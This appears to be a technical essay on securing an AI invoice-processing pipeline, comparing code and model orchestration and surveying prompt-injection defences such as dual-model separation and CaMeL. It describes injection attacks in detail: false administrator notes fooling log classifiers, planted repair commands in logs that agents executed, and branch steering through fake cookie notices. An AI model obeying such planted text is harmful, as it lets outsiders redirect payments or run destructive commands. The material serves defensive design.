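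Repair can help even more. If a check catches and corrects four in five mistakes, a step that is 99% reliable becomes 99.8% reliable, and the chance of a correct 50-step run rises from 61% to 90%. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that errors compound in its working product and that minor failures can be disastrous without precautions. The software therefore saves checkpoints and retries failed operations. The developers also found that telling an agent that a tool was failing and letting it adapt worked surprisingly well.

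A check can also introduce errors. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared the first and final answers of a group of agents that discussed school mathematics problems. Among 371 problems, the discussion corrected 6 wrong answers and changed 36 right answers to wrong ones. These problems were a subset of one run of one system, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere, but the result shows that a designer can't assume more review means fewer errors.

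In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) estimate that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and 4.4-fold when a central orchestrator could check their work. Both estimates come from token counts in the execution records and describe the extra work that coordination failures cause, though people could easily misread them as measuring how errors compound. The multi-agent systems failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

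Compounding errors are a good reason to run a long loop with code instead of a model when code can do the job. But only a direct comparison can show whether model control fails in practice.

### Comparing code and model control

Qi and colleagues compare two agents on OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer through its graphical interface. Their own agent, which runs its loop in code and calls Claude Sonnet 4.6 for judgements, completed 86.8% of tasks with a limit of 15 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a standard agent loop scored 72.1% with a limit of 100 steps.

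Control of the loop was not the only difference. Qi and colleagues built their agent for three parts of OSWorld and tested it only on those, while the score for the standard loop comes from the benchmark's public leaderboard. The two systems had different supporting software, and a step may cover more work in one than in the other. The 72.1% also seems to include parts of OSWorld outside the three, because no weighting of the separate scores produces both totals. This last mismatch doesn't explain the gap, since the code-driven agent was ahead in each part:

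| Part of OSWorld | Code-driven loop, 15 steps | Standard loop, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 93.5% | 78.5% |
| Tasks across several applications | 80.0% | 60.2% |
| Operating system | 100.0% | 91.7% |

The result shows that a carefully built program around a model can beat the same model in a general loop on tasks the builders had in mind. Moving control into code and the builders' knowledge of the tasks could both explain the gain, and the result can't separate their contributions.

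Lwin and Kumar (2026) isolate the question better in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*. They had models translate programs into Python from COBOL, a language that many banks and governments still rely on. The programs came from a standard test suite and averaged about 1,200 lines. In one condition, code fixed the order of the tools, the checks and the retries. In the other, the model chose all of these and decided when to stop. Both conditions used the same models, prompts, tools and source programs.

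Lwin and Kumar ran each translation repeatedly. They measured accuracy as the share of test inputs on which the translated program gave the same output as the original. A run counted as a success only if the translation passed every test without a runtime error. They also looked at the worst runs, using the 5th percentile of accuracy and the average accuracy in the worst tenth of runs.

| Model | Control | Accuracy | Success rate | 5th percentile of accuracy | Average of worst tenth |
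|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code | 96.6% | 90.2% | 95.9% | 95.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model | 96.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Code | 96.9% | 91.0% | 96.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Model | 96.4% | 93.7% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Code | 96.1% | 87.2% | 95.1% | 94.3% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Model | 95.8% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 93.4% |

With all three models, code control had slightly higher accuracy and better worst cases, but model control had a higher success rate. Model control had lower accuracy despite producing perfect translations more often because its imperfect ones were worse. If a successful run has an accuracy of 100%, the averages imply that failed runs gave the right output on about 65% to 70% of tests under code control and 43% to 56% under model control.

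The higher success rate does not fit the compounding argument, which predicts that a model in charge of its own steps should finish correctly less often. Perhaps the benefit of letting the model choose a different repair after a failure outweighed its mistakes about control. But the gaps are small, at most half a point for accuracy and 1.6 to 3.4 points for success. When the researchers compared one finished translation per program, those produced under code control passed 9,006 of the suite's 9,346 tests and those produced under model control passed 8,986.

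The two differ more clearly in cost. Model control used up to 3.5 times as many tokens as code control. For the most demanding groups of programs, a successful translation often took 1.75 to 2.25 million tokens under model control and about 400,000 to 700,000 under code control. In one group, each translation cost more than $140 under model control and about $40 under code control.

Lwin and Kumar tested a single agent without an attacker, so their study provides no direct evidence about injections or handovers between agents. Translation is also unusually well suited to control by code, because its stages are known in advance and tests can check the result. Invoice processing has known stages too, but only some of its results can be checked this way. Code can compare an invoice with an order, but tests can't establish whether a supplier's story is true. For invoices that follow the ordinary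 path, the study suggests that moving the orchestrator into code would save the company money with little or no loss of quality.

### Where a model should choose the steps

The discussion so far concerns tasks with a known structure. Qi and colleagues do not extend their claim to fully exploratory work, such as research without defined stages. Lwin and Kumar expect model control to remain useful when requirements are incomplete.

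The usual argument for a reasoning role is that fixed rules fail on requests nobody foresaw. Trombino, Pecorella and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* that a predefined workflow in a general-purpose system must either call every agent for each request, which is wasteful, or call a fixed subset, which is bound to fail when a request falls outside it. Zhou and Chan (2026) propose an orchestrator with fixed rules in *ORCH*, but they also note that hand-written routing rules, though easy to interpret, take expert effort and adapt poorly to new types of task.

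Trombino and colleagues compared two ways for a model to route office questions among seven agents, including ones for accounting, IT and law, but they did not measure how a fixed workflow performs. In the simpler system, the orchestrator reads a description of each agent. It can misroute an employee's report of a broken entry badge, because the office management agent's description doesn't mention badges and the IT agent's mentions malfunctions. In their own system, when the orchestrator is uncertain, it asks all the agents whether their documents cover the question, and each replies with a short signal such as yes or no.

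On 140 questions, the simpler system chose the right agent 43.6% of the time with brief descriptions and 68.6% with detailed ones. The new system reached 87.1% and 95.0%, but it was slower, taking 567 seconds instead of 106 with the brief descriptions, and used more than twice as many tokens. Every question had exactly one suitable agent, so the test contained none of the out-of-scope requests that the argument is about. The test also assumed honest agents. The improvement came from answers of a word or two, so the result is better evidence that a router needs good information than that it needs freedom.

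Research is a stronger case because each finding affects what is worth looking for next, so nobody can write the steps in advance. Anthropic's research system has a lead agent that plans an investigation and creates sub-agents to search in parallel. In an internal test, a version with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents outperformed Claude Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. When asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the multi-agent system divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

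Part of that gain came from using more tokens. Anthropic reports that its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores on a public browsing test. Early versions of the lead agent created as many as 50 sub-agents for simple questions, so the developers added guidance to the prompts on how many agents and searches to use for a given question.

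Kim and colleagues studied when such a structure helps. They ran 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement of agents, with similar limits on total computation, and compared each multi-agent arrangement with a single agent. The results for a central orchestrator varied widely.

| Type of task | Single agent | Central orchestrator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
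| Web research | 31.8% | about the same | +0.2% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | slightly lower | −1.2% |
| Planning in a building game | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis improved with multiple agents because they could study filings, news and other sources at the same time. In the game, each action depended on the one before. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and made the wall. The orchestrator assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third agent's work was necessary. Adding agents also tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

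The invoice pipeline looks more like the office tasks and the game than like the financial analysis, because its steps depend on each other and most emails are easy. The comparison is indirect, though, because Kim and colleagues tested model-led groups against a single model, not against code.

Research from 2026 gives little reason to expect a large general benefit from extra agents. Fu and colleagues compared six multi-agent designs with a single agent on 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks, running each design three times with GPT-4.1. One design scored 3 points higher than the single agent, and the other five scored 1.7 to 8.8 points lower. One of those five used more than four times as many tokens.

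Their most relevant finding for a designer comes from GAIA, a separate benchmark of 165 tasks that involve searching, reading files and using tools. The best design there, Jarvis, has four fixed stages: plan the task, choose the models, carry out the work and write the answer. Models do the planning and the work within those stages. Jarvis solved 46.7% of the tasks, against 37.6% for the single agent, and used fewer tokens. This was a single run and the gap is 15 tasks, but the result suggests that fixed stages can be combined with model judgement even when the tasks are unpredictable.

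In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) tested three fixed procedures that call a model several times: revising an answer, choosing among several answers, and debate. Across chess puzzles, programming and mathematics, the largest average gain over a single call was 4.6 points, at roughly two to four times the tokens. The gain did not grow with problem difficulty and depended much more on the model, so a company would have to test a procedure with the model it intends to use.

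*WorkflowOps* (2026) comes closest to measuring how much it helps to prepare for unforeseen tasks. Its system can create new agents during a run if the existing ones seem insufficient. Turning this feature on raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, or about five problems on a test set of 300, but used 2.7 times as many tokens. The paper recommends leaving it off when the existing agents already cover the expected tasks.

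None of these studies compares a model orchestrator with code on requests that the programmers didn't anticipate, and none includes an attacker. Unforeseen requests are a sound reason to use a model, since a rule can't cover a case that nobody thought of. But a company has to find out from its own mail how often such requests occur and how well a model handles them.

### Exceptions in the invoice pipeline

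Suppose 900 of the 1,000 daily emails fit the written rules. The other 100 lack an order number, combine two invoices in one attachment, or differ from the order in a way that needs explaining. If a clerk spends five minutes on each of those, they take more than eight hours a day, so the company has a reason to want a model to handle them.

One option is to let code handle the 900 routine invoices and a model orchestrate the 100 exceptions. The model would then read about 600 sub-agent reports a day instead of 6,000. The risk does not fall by the same 90%, however, because the sender can decide which path an email takes. Leaving out the order number turns any invoice into an exception. An attacker who knows or guesses how the pipeline works will send every hostile email that way, so the company has to protect the exception path as if it will receive all of them.

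The model on that path can still search the orders by supplier name, suggest a match and draft a question to the buyer. It shouldn't be able to release a payment or change the bank account in the supplier register. If its suggestion is an order number, code can check the invoice against that order as usual. If it is a judgement, such as accepting the £900 increase that a supplier says the buyer agreed to by telephone, a person should confirm it with the buyer. If the model's preparation cuts the clerk's time to one minute per exception, the 100 emails take less than two hours.

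Exceptions should also become less common as developers write rules for the ones that recur. For example, if the log shows that suppliers regularly put two invoices in one attachment, a developer can add a rule for that case. Qi and colleagues propose letting a model write such rules, which the system would adopt once they pass its tests. For payments, a developer should also review each new rule, because the model may have written it after reading suppliers' emails.

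## Confining models to routing, collection and logging

Because code sets the order of the steps, the invoice pipeline normally needs models only to route emails and read invoices. Both models still read whatever a supplier sends, so the company should design their roles assuming that some emails will be used to take them over.

In June 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues set out the principle that once an agent in such a role has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with negative side effects on the system or its environment. At a minimum, the agent must have no tools that could corrupt records or disclose confidential data. Its output must also be safe for whoever receives it, because a reply can contain text that steers the next agent or a link that leaks data. In a commentary on their work, Willison advises designers to assume that anyone who gets hostile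 text into a prompt fully controls what the model does next.

The invoice pipeline can't follow the principle fully, because its purpose is to let suppliers' emails lead to payments. But every payment should also depend on something the sender can't write, such as the buyer's order.

### Three patterns for narrow roles

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns. Three of them (plan-then-execute, dual-model and code-then-execute) are for tasks in which a model has to plan. The other three suit mechanical tasks.

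In the action-selector pattern, a model translates a request into one or more predefined actions and never sees the results. A customer service chatbot might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the password and payment settings. Hostile text in the order database can't affect the model, because the model never reads it. Whoever writes the request still influences which action the model chooses. In the invoice pipeline, the sender writes the text that the router reads, so every option on the router's list has to be safe even when an attacker picks it.

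The map-reduce pattern limits how far a hostile document's influence can spread. For example, an agent may have to find the files that contain this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files, an instruction in one of them could make it send the others to an attacker. In the safer version, the map stage uses a separate model to read each file and return only true or false. The reduce stage then combines the answers and sends the matching files. This stage can be ordinary code, or a model if software first checks that the answers contain only permitted values. An attacker can still get a hostile file sent to accounts, but could have done the same with a real invoice. The file can't affect how any other file is handled, provided that a model used in the reduce stage doesn't open the files itself.

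The context-minimisation pattern removes untrusted text once the system has taken what it needs. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a car and adds an instruction to offer a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the software deletes the customer's message before the model reads the results and writes a reply. This works only if the customer's words don't remain elsewhere in the model's context. In a medical example, a model summarizes a patient's symptoms for a doctor and later explains the doctor's diagnosis to the patient. Deleting the patient's message leaves the summary, which can still contain an injection. Deleting the summary too removes that risk, but then the explanation can't respond to anything the patient said. A compromise is to keep the symptoms as a structured record with no free text.

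In the invoice pipeline, the router is a kind of action selector. The reading model handles each email in a fresh call, and the later steps on the ordinary path receive a few fields instead of the email's text.

### Building a router

A router can be a table of rules, a classifier trained on past emails, or a language model restricted to a closed list of labels.

| Router | How it chooses | Main drawback | How a hostile sender can influence it |
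|---|---|---|---|
| Rule table | Code checks the sender, the subject line and the type of attachment | Staff must write and update the rules | By imitating an email that fits a rule |
| Trained classifier | A statistical model scores each queue, based on emails that staff have already sorted | It needs training examples, and its decisions are hard to explain | By using words that raise the score of one queue |
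| Language model with a closed list | The model reads the email and names a queue | It costs more per email, and small changes in wording can change its choice | By planting instructions or false claims |

Zhou and Chan rate rule-based routing as cheap to run, and learned routing as costly and opaque. The company can use rules for the emails they clearly fit and a model for the rest. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a classifier makes a single decision about a whole message, so an attacker can get a forbidden request through by attaching it to a permitted one. An email that contains both an invoice and a request to change bank details should therefore go to a person, whichever router the company uses.

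*Beyond Forecasting* (Pu and Zhou, 2026) describes a closed-list router in enough detail to copy, although it chooses among investment rules instead of queues. The model first labels the state of the market. It then answers "hold" or "switch", and names a replacement from a list supplied by the software only if it answers "switch". The model can't place trades or change a rule's settings. The software checks each reply against the permitted values and uses a fixed fallback if the reply is invalid. It also keeps the raw replies so that people can investigate failures.

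If a reply is not in the required format, one version of this router's software searches it for recognizable wording, which would be risky with hostile input. In the invoice pipeline, the search could find a queue name that the model had only quoted from an email. A stricter check would reject any reply that is not exactly one permitted label. Pu and Zhou's results support trying simple methods first. The model-based router had the best risk-adjusted returns in three of four markets, but two simpler methods beat it in the most stable one.

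Suppose the company's eight queues are invoices, credit notes, account statements, payment reminders, order queries, changes to supplier details, junk and manual review. The software sends the model the email and the eight names. If the reply isn't one of those names, the software tries once more, and if that also fails, it assigns the email to manual review. Many model providers can also restrict the output to a given format during generation. The check in code is still worth keeping because it adds almost no overhead and works with any model.

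Restricting a model to a closed list of labels limits what a wrong answer can be, but does not necessarily make wrong answers rarer. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on artificial security logs, with 120 malicious entries in each condition and hostile text in one field of each entry. Text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions never got an entry classified as benign, but a false administrator's note saying the entry was on an approved list succeeded 68% of the time. Marking the fields as untrusted data reduced this to 15%, but when the researchers also restricted the output to fixed labels, the rate was 33%. They suggest that the false authority tips more decisions when the model has fewer possible answers. The 15% and 33% rates are for one older model and have margins of error of 7 to 9 percentage points.

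The router's safety therefore depends on what each queue leads to. If every payment must go through the matching step, an attacker who controls the label gains little. But if a queue called "urgent, pay today" skipped matching, any sender would have a way to trigger a payment.

### Collecting emails and extracting fields

Code can handle collection without a model. It can download messages from the company's mailbox and, where suppliers send links instead of attachments, fetch files from a list of approved addresses. Links to any other address go to manual review. A model that was free to choose the address could be tricked into downloading a hostile file or leaking data by including it in the address.

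The code should store each email and attachment exactly as it arrived, where no agent can change it. It can also calculate a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Later steps refer to the original by number. If a payment turns out to be wrong, staff can see what the supplier sent, including any hidden text.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting the work between two models. The first reads untrusted text and extracts the information that the pipeline needs. It can pass on only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. It can return several values at once, but the designer limits the length of any list so that an attacker can't encode a message in it. The second model, which has tools but never reads the original text, acts on those values.

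The tests used three agents. In the shopping agent, the first model scored each product review from 0 to 10 for support and for relevance, and the second model saw the median scores. The calendar agent turned emails into a list of predefined time slots. The bug-fixing agent had to identify files without passing on their names, which are free text, so the software numbered the files, the first model returned a number, and the software looked up the name.

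| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Jacob and colleagues used one attack text for each agent, so the zeros are weak evidence about other attacks. The design is stronger evidence, because a score such as 7 can't contain an instruction.

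The reading model in the invoice pipeline can use the same technique. It returns the supplier as a position in the supplier register, the amount as a whole number of pence, and the order number and bank account as digits. The company needs a fifth field, the supplier's invoice number, so that code doesn't pay the same invoice twice. This field is the hardest to restrict because each supplier invents its own numbers, often with letters in them.

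### How much information an outsider can pass on

A designer can calculate how much a hijacked model could pass to the next step. If a model chooses one of *N* values, its answer carries at most

*I* = log₂ *N*

bits of information. For a string of *L* characters drawn from an alphabet of *A* characters, *N* is *A*ᴸ and the limit is *L* × log₂ *A*. The limits for the invoice pipeline, with some assumptions about its records, are as follows.

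| Output | Permitted values | Limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Match or no match | 2 | 1 |
| Queue | 8 | 3 |
| Supplier | 2,000 entries in the register | 11 |
| Amount | Any number of pence below £1 million | 27 |
| Order number | 8 digits | 27 |
| Bank account | 14 digits, including the sort code | 47 |
| Invoice number | 12 capital letters or digits | 62 |
| Free summary | 1,200 letters or spaces | About 5,700 |

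A sender cannot fit an instruction into 3 bits, but a 1,200-character summary has room for a complete set of instructions and a reason to follow them. The invoice number has room for a short instruction such as PAYNOWNOHOLD, which has 12 characters and would pass a check for letters and digits.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could safely read descriptions of outside software if strict formatting limited the names in them, for example to 30 characters. Willison doubts that this is strict enough. His counterexample, run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance, is 29 characters long and refers to a command that deletes files. A 30-character name made of lower-case letters, digits and underscores can carry about 156 bits of information.

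An attacker can also spread text across several short values. If a model reads a list of the day's invoice numbers, someone who sends five invoices with 12-character numbers controls 60 characters of what it reads. The simplest solution is to let only code read invoice numbers, since code can find duplicates by comparing strings without interpreting them. Where a model needs a number, the designer should set a maximum, because a sufficiently long number can encode any text.

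Checks against the company's records reduce these limits further. If code compares the bank account with the register and passes on only whether they match, the account's 47 bits become one bit. Payment should then use the account in the register, not the copy the model extracted.

However, the calculation measures how much a sender can communicate, not how much damage the message can do. If a model checked whether an invoice matched its order, its answer would carry 1 bit, the smallest amount in the table, but a false "match" could release £40,000. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent deception, since an attacker can still cause the first model to return misleading values.

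The designer has to consider the worst value each field permits as well as the field's size. If the model that reads the invoice returns £9,000 for a £900 order, code finds the discrepancy and holds the invoice. Code can also detect an attacker's bank account because it doesn't match the register. But no later check would catch a false match result returned by a model, so code should calculate that result from the extracted fields and the company's records.

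Even then, a supplier could invoice for a genuine order whose goods never arrived. Every field would be correct, and the supplier wouldn't need an injection. To catch this, the code would have to check a delivery record that the supplier can't write to.

### Keeping the log

The software around the models should write the log. It can directly record which email it processed, what each model returned, which rule it applied and what happened next. If a model wrote the entries, an injected instruction could make it omit or falsify the entry recording the attack.

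An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to change or delete old ones. The company can enforce this through storage permissions, and it can make tampering visible by linking the entries. Each entry *e*ᵢ gets a hash calculated from its contents and the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

where *H* is the hash function. Changing an old entry would change its hash and every later one. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system.

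Log entries should identify the stored email by its number and not quote it. The models' raw replies help in finding faults, but they may repeat a supplier's words, so they belong in a separate file that no model with authority reads.

The danger of hostile text in a log is clearest when a model reads the log to fix something. An attacker can plant such text without access to the log, because software often copies a user's input into the error message it causes. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested agents that investigate faults in cloud services. Shah put 32 hostile passages, some worded as official repair procedures, in realistic logs and tested each passage five times on eight models. The test software intercepted the agents' commands instead of running them.

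When the prompt allowed agents to fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials. The rate was 52.5% for GPT-4o, 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Devstral 2 treated the log as an authority on what to do, and its output justified a command on the grounds that "the resolution is documented in the logs".

The rate of exact copying also understates the influence of the planted text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected an injection in 72% of trials but still issued dangerous commands of its own in 19%, compared with none when the logs were harmless. None of the three detection tools that examined the logs found more than one of the 32 passages, although all of them caught the same text outside a log. Telling the agents to investigate without fixing anything reduced exact copying to below 2% for every model except Llama, which still copied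 commands in 30% of trials.

Removing a model's ability to run commands prevents this kind of damage, but its log reports can still mislead the people who rely on them. Pandey and Bhujang had GPT-4o-mini summarize malicious log entries that contained a fake end-of-log marker and a verdict of "benign". Without defences, this injection succeeded in 96% of cases. Most of the resulting summaries omitted or played down the malicious activity without repeating the false verdict, so a check for that verdict would have missed nearly all of them. With the output restricted to prewritten forms, the injection still succeeded in 38% of cases.

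A model can help people search a log even if the model reads little of it. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes Sieve, a tool that gives a model a few sample lines and has it write a program to search the whole log. An attacker's text can still reach the model if it appears in a sample. The paper suggests removing suspicious content before sampling, having a person review the program, and comparing the results of several generated programs. The invoice company has an easier option because its own software defines the log's format. Its developers can give the model invented sample entries that contain nothing from a supplier.

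### How a narrow role becomes a reasoning role

Useful new features tend to widen mechanical roles. For example, staff might ask for a short summary of each email so they don't have to open it. If the summary also goes to the model that handles discrepancies, the collection stage again passes free text from suppliers to a model whose answer affects payments. A summary for staff is less dangerous if no model receives it and it links to the original email, but it can still mislead a clerk who reads only the summary.

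Developers may want the router to explain its choices so they can find mistakes. Pu and Zhou's router gives a reason of fewer than 24 words with each market label. This is fairly safe there because the model reads market data, not messages from strangers. In the invoice pipeline, a 23-word reason could carry about 660 bits, compared with 3 for the label. A reason chosen from a fixed list of 16 would carry 4 bits. The router could also return the number of the line that determined its choice, and a clerk could look it up in the original. Pandey and Bhujang similarly recommend that a model reading security logs cite the fields that support any benign verdict.

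A logging model that decides which events are important can leave some of them out of the log. An attacker could keep a hostile email out just by making it seem routine. The storage saved is too small to justify this risk. At 1,000 emails a day, with six one-kilobyte entries for each, a full log takes up about 2.2 gigabytes a year. The software can keep every entry and use written rules to alert staff to large payments or changed bank accounts.

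The smallest of these changes adds a ninth label to the router's list, "other (please describe)", which allows any text. Before approving a change to a mechanical role, developers should check that they can still list every permitted value and say what the pipeline will do with each one. If they can't, they should protect the role as they would a reasoning role.

### Measuring what is lost

The most obvious cost of a closed list is that unusual emails end up in manual review. Pu and Zhou define a measure of how often a router relies on its fallback:

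fallback rate = decisions made by the fallback / all decisions

If 40 of the day's 1,000 emails reach manual review this way, the rate is 4%. A clerk who spends five minutes on each needs three hours and 20 minutes. The company should count invalid replies separately from emails that the model itself assigned to manual review, because invalid replies point to a technical fault and the model's own assignments point to difficult emails. It should also track both by sender, since a sudden rise could mean that a large supplier has changed its invoices or that someone is flooding the queue to wear down the staff.

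A low fallback rate doesn't prove that the router works, because a router that always names a valid queue has a rate of zero however many emails it misplaces. Staff therefore also need to check a random sample of routed emails. If they find four mistakes in 200, the estimated error rate is 2%, and the true rate is probably between 1% and 5%. The sample should include emails from every queue, since a purely random one might contain very few from a small but important queue, such as the one for changes to supplier details.

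Information that has no field is harder to notice. Suppose a supplier attaches an invoice for ten chairs but writes in the email that two were damaged and asks the company to wait for a corrected invoice. The reading model fills in all five fields accurately, the invoice matches the order, and code pays the full amount. The email never reaches manual review because nothing appears wrong.

This loss is greater when more of the information needed for a task is in prose. Jacob and colleagues found no loss for shopping or scheduling, but the bug-fixing agent completed 23 percentage points fewer tasks, which they attribute to the importance of natural-language context in the bug reports. Processing ordinary invoices is probably closer to scheduling, whereas handling a disputed invoice is more like fixing a bug from a report.

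The company can recover some of the lost information with one more true-or-false field, which the reading model sets to true if the email contains anything else that might affect the payment. If the field is true, code sends the email to a clerk. An attacker could force the value to false, but the invoice would still have to pass every other check.

Because the company stores the original emails, it can also measure how many correct decisions it loses overall by keeping the roles narrow. It can run a day's emails through a version of the pipeline with broader roles and no access to payments, then have clerks judge the cases where the two versions disagree. If the broader version is right in 12 of those cases and the narrow version in five, the narrow roles result in seven fewer correct decisions per 1,000 emails.

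## Letting a model plan without reading untrusted text

The invoice pipeline's exception path needs a model that can plan, because the right steps differ from email to email. That model is much harder to attack if it plans from the clerk's request alone, before the supplier's text can influence it.

Suppose email 4127 contains an invoice with no order number. The clerk asks the system to find the supplier's open order and, if the amounts differ, to send the buyer a note about the difference. Nothing in this request comes from the supplier, so a model can plan the task from it without reading untrusted text. Three design patterns keep the plan separate from that text while the system carries out the task, and each builds on the one before.

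### From a fixed list to a program

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text, and software refuses any call that isn't on the list. For email 4127, the model would list calls to read the email, search the orders and send a message. This gives the system control-flow integrity, but the same model reads the email before it fills in the details of the later calls, so the supplier can still influence those details.

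The pattern also requires a request free of untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that users sometimes paste hostile text into a prompt without realizing it. If the clerk copied the supplier's explanation into the request, the model would read it before planning. In this pattern and the other two, the clerk should refer to the email only by its number.

The dual-model pattern keeps untrusted text away from the planning model. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) wanted an assistant that could update his to-do list from a colleague's email but would not obey an email telling it to delete all his messages. The privileged planning model receives the request and can use tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text.

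An executor, which is ordinary software, connects the privileged and quarantined models. When a task requires the supplier's name, the privileged model sends a request to the quarantined model to find it, and the executor stores the answer under a label such as $SUPPLIER. The privileged model sees only the label. It can request a search for $SUPPLIER, and the executor inserts the real name when it runs the search. Extracted values can be free text in the dual-model pattern because the privileged model never reads them. Jacob and colleagues' design has to restrict these values to numbers and choices from a list because it lets the model with tools see them.

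In the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a program. The one for email 4127 might look like this:

```
mail    = read_email(4127)
invoice = extract(mail, ["supplier", "amount"])
order   = find_open_order(invoice.supplier)
if invoice.amount != order.amount:
    note = summarize_difference(mail, order)
    send_message(order.buyer, note)
```

Here `extract` and `summarize_difference` call the quarantined model, and the comparison in the fourth line is ordinary code. A fixed list of calls can't express that condition. The program also shows where every value comes from and where it goes, so software can check the values as well as the actions.

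### How CaMeL checks each value

Even when the two models are separated, a program can call the right tool with a value that the attacker supplied. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in March 2025, adds a check on the values passed to tools. Willison welcomed it as a fix for a flaw in his own pattern.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, and the executor runs it. When the program needs information from untrusted text, the executor calls the quarantined model, which returns a structured value. For each value, the executor keeps a record of where it came from (its provenance) and who may read it. Before each tool call, the executor runs a policy, a Python function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their records.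 The function either allows the call or refuses it with a reason.

In one example, a program reads the messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends a message to that address. The plan is sensible, but anyone who can post in the channel could have planted a false address. A policy that blocks recipients taken from untrusted sources would stop the message.

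Values calculated from other values need a provenance too. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, ranks sources from most to least trusted: constants in the program, the user's request, outside tools and the quarantined model. A new value *y* gets the rank of its least trusted input:

prov(*y*) = max( prov(*x*₁), …, prov(*x*ₙ) )

where a higher rank means less trust.

For email 4127, the buyer's address comes from the company's own order database, but the program found the order by using a supplier name that the quarantined model extracted. If the address inherits that name's low trust under this rule, a policy requiring a trusted recipient will block a harmless message. A more useful policy would allow any address in the staff directory, however the program found it. A payment tool would need a stricter policy that repeats the ordinary path's checks on the account and the amount.

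CaMeL checks a call only when the program reaches it, so a run can fail at its last step after the company has paid to run all the earlier ones. CaMeLoT checks the program before it starts. It converts the program into a finite set of states and tests them against rules about the order of events. In the invoice pipeline, one rule might be that every path to a payment must first pass through a match. If a program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns the path that breaks it, and the privileged model tries to repair the program. The conversion simplifies loops, so the check can reject some safe programs.

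CaMeL's early results on AgentDojo showed strong security but a large loss of utility. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) cites a utility of about 35% from the original paper, apparently with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and reports 30.9% with that model after cutting the planner's permitted attempts from ten to three. The undefended agent completed 61.9% of tasks, but 41.5% of attacks on it succeeded, compared with none against CaMeL. These figures are for one 2025 model, and the quality of the planner makes a large difference. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried nine planners in a version of CaMeL on 17 computer tasks, and the best completed 12 while the worst completed four.

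### What a hostile email can still do

CaMeL prevents an attacker from adding actions, but hostile text can still affect the values that pass through the program. Policies catch only some of the harmful values.

For example, an injection could change the content of a permitted message. The program for email 4127 sends the buyer a note that the quarantined model wrote after reading the email. An injection could make the model write that the finance department has approved the higher price and that no reply is needed. A policy on recipients would let the note through because the tool and the recipient are both correct. The company could avoid this by having code build the note from the two amounts and a link to the original email.

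An attacker can also influence which branch of the program runs, an attack Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. If a program accepts a price increase whenever the quarantined model finds that the buyer agreed to it, a supplier can get an increase accepted by falsely claiming that the buyer agreed.

Foerster and colleagues demonstrated branch steering on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Since many websites open with a cookie notice, the agents' programs routinely look for one and click its button. The researchers placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The quarantined model returned the position of the fake button, and the program's next click took the agent to a page the attacker controlled. The attack always worked when the program handled cookies roughly as the researchers expected.

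They then added checks by other models. One check compared each click with the underlying structure of the page. It detected 6 of 10 attacks and raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks. A stronger version, which also had a second model examine the screenshot, detected 5 of 10 more advanced attacks and raised false alarms on 3 of 17 harmless tasks.

These tests did not use CaMeL's policies because a click at a given position has no fixed meaning for a policy to check. The invoice pipeline's tools have clear purposes, so policies are more useful there.

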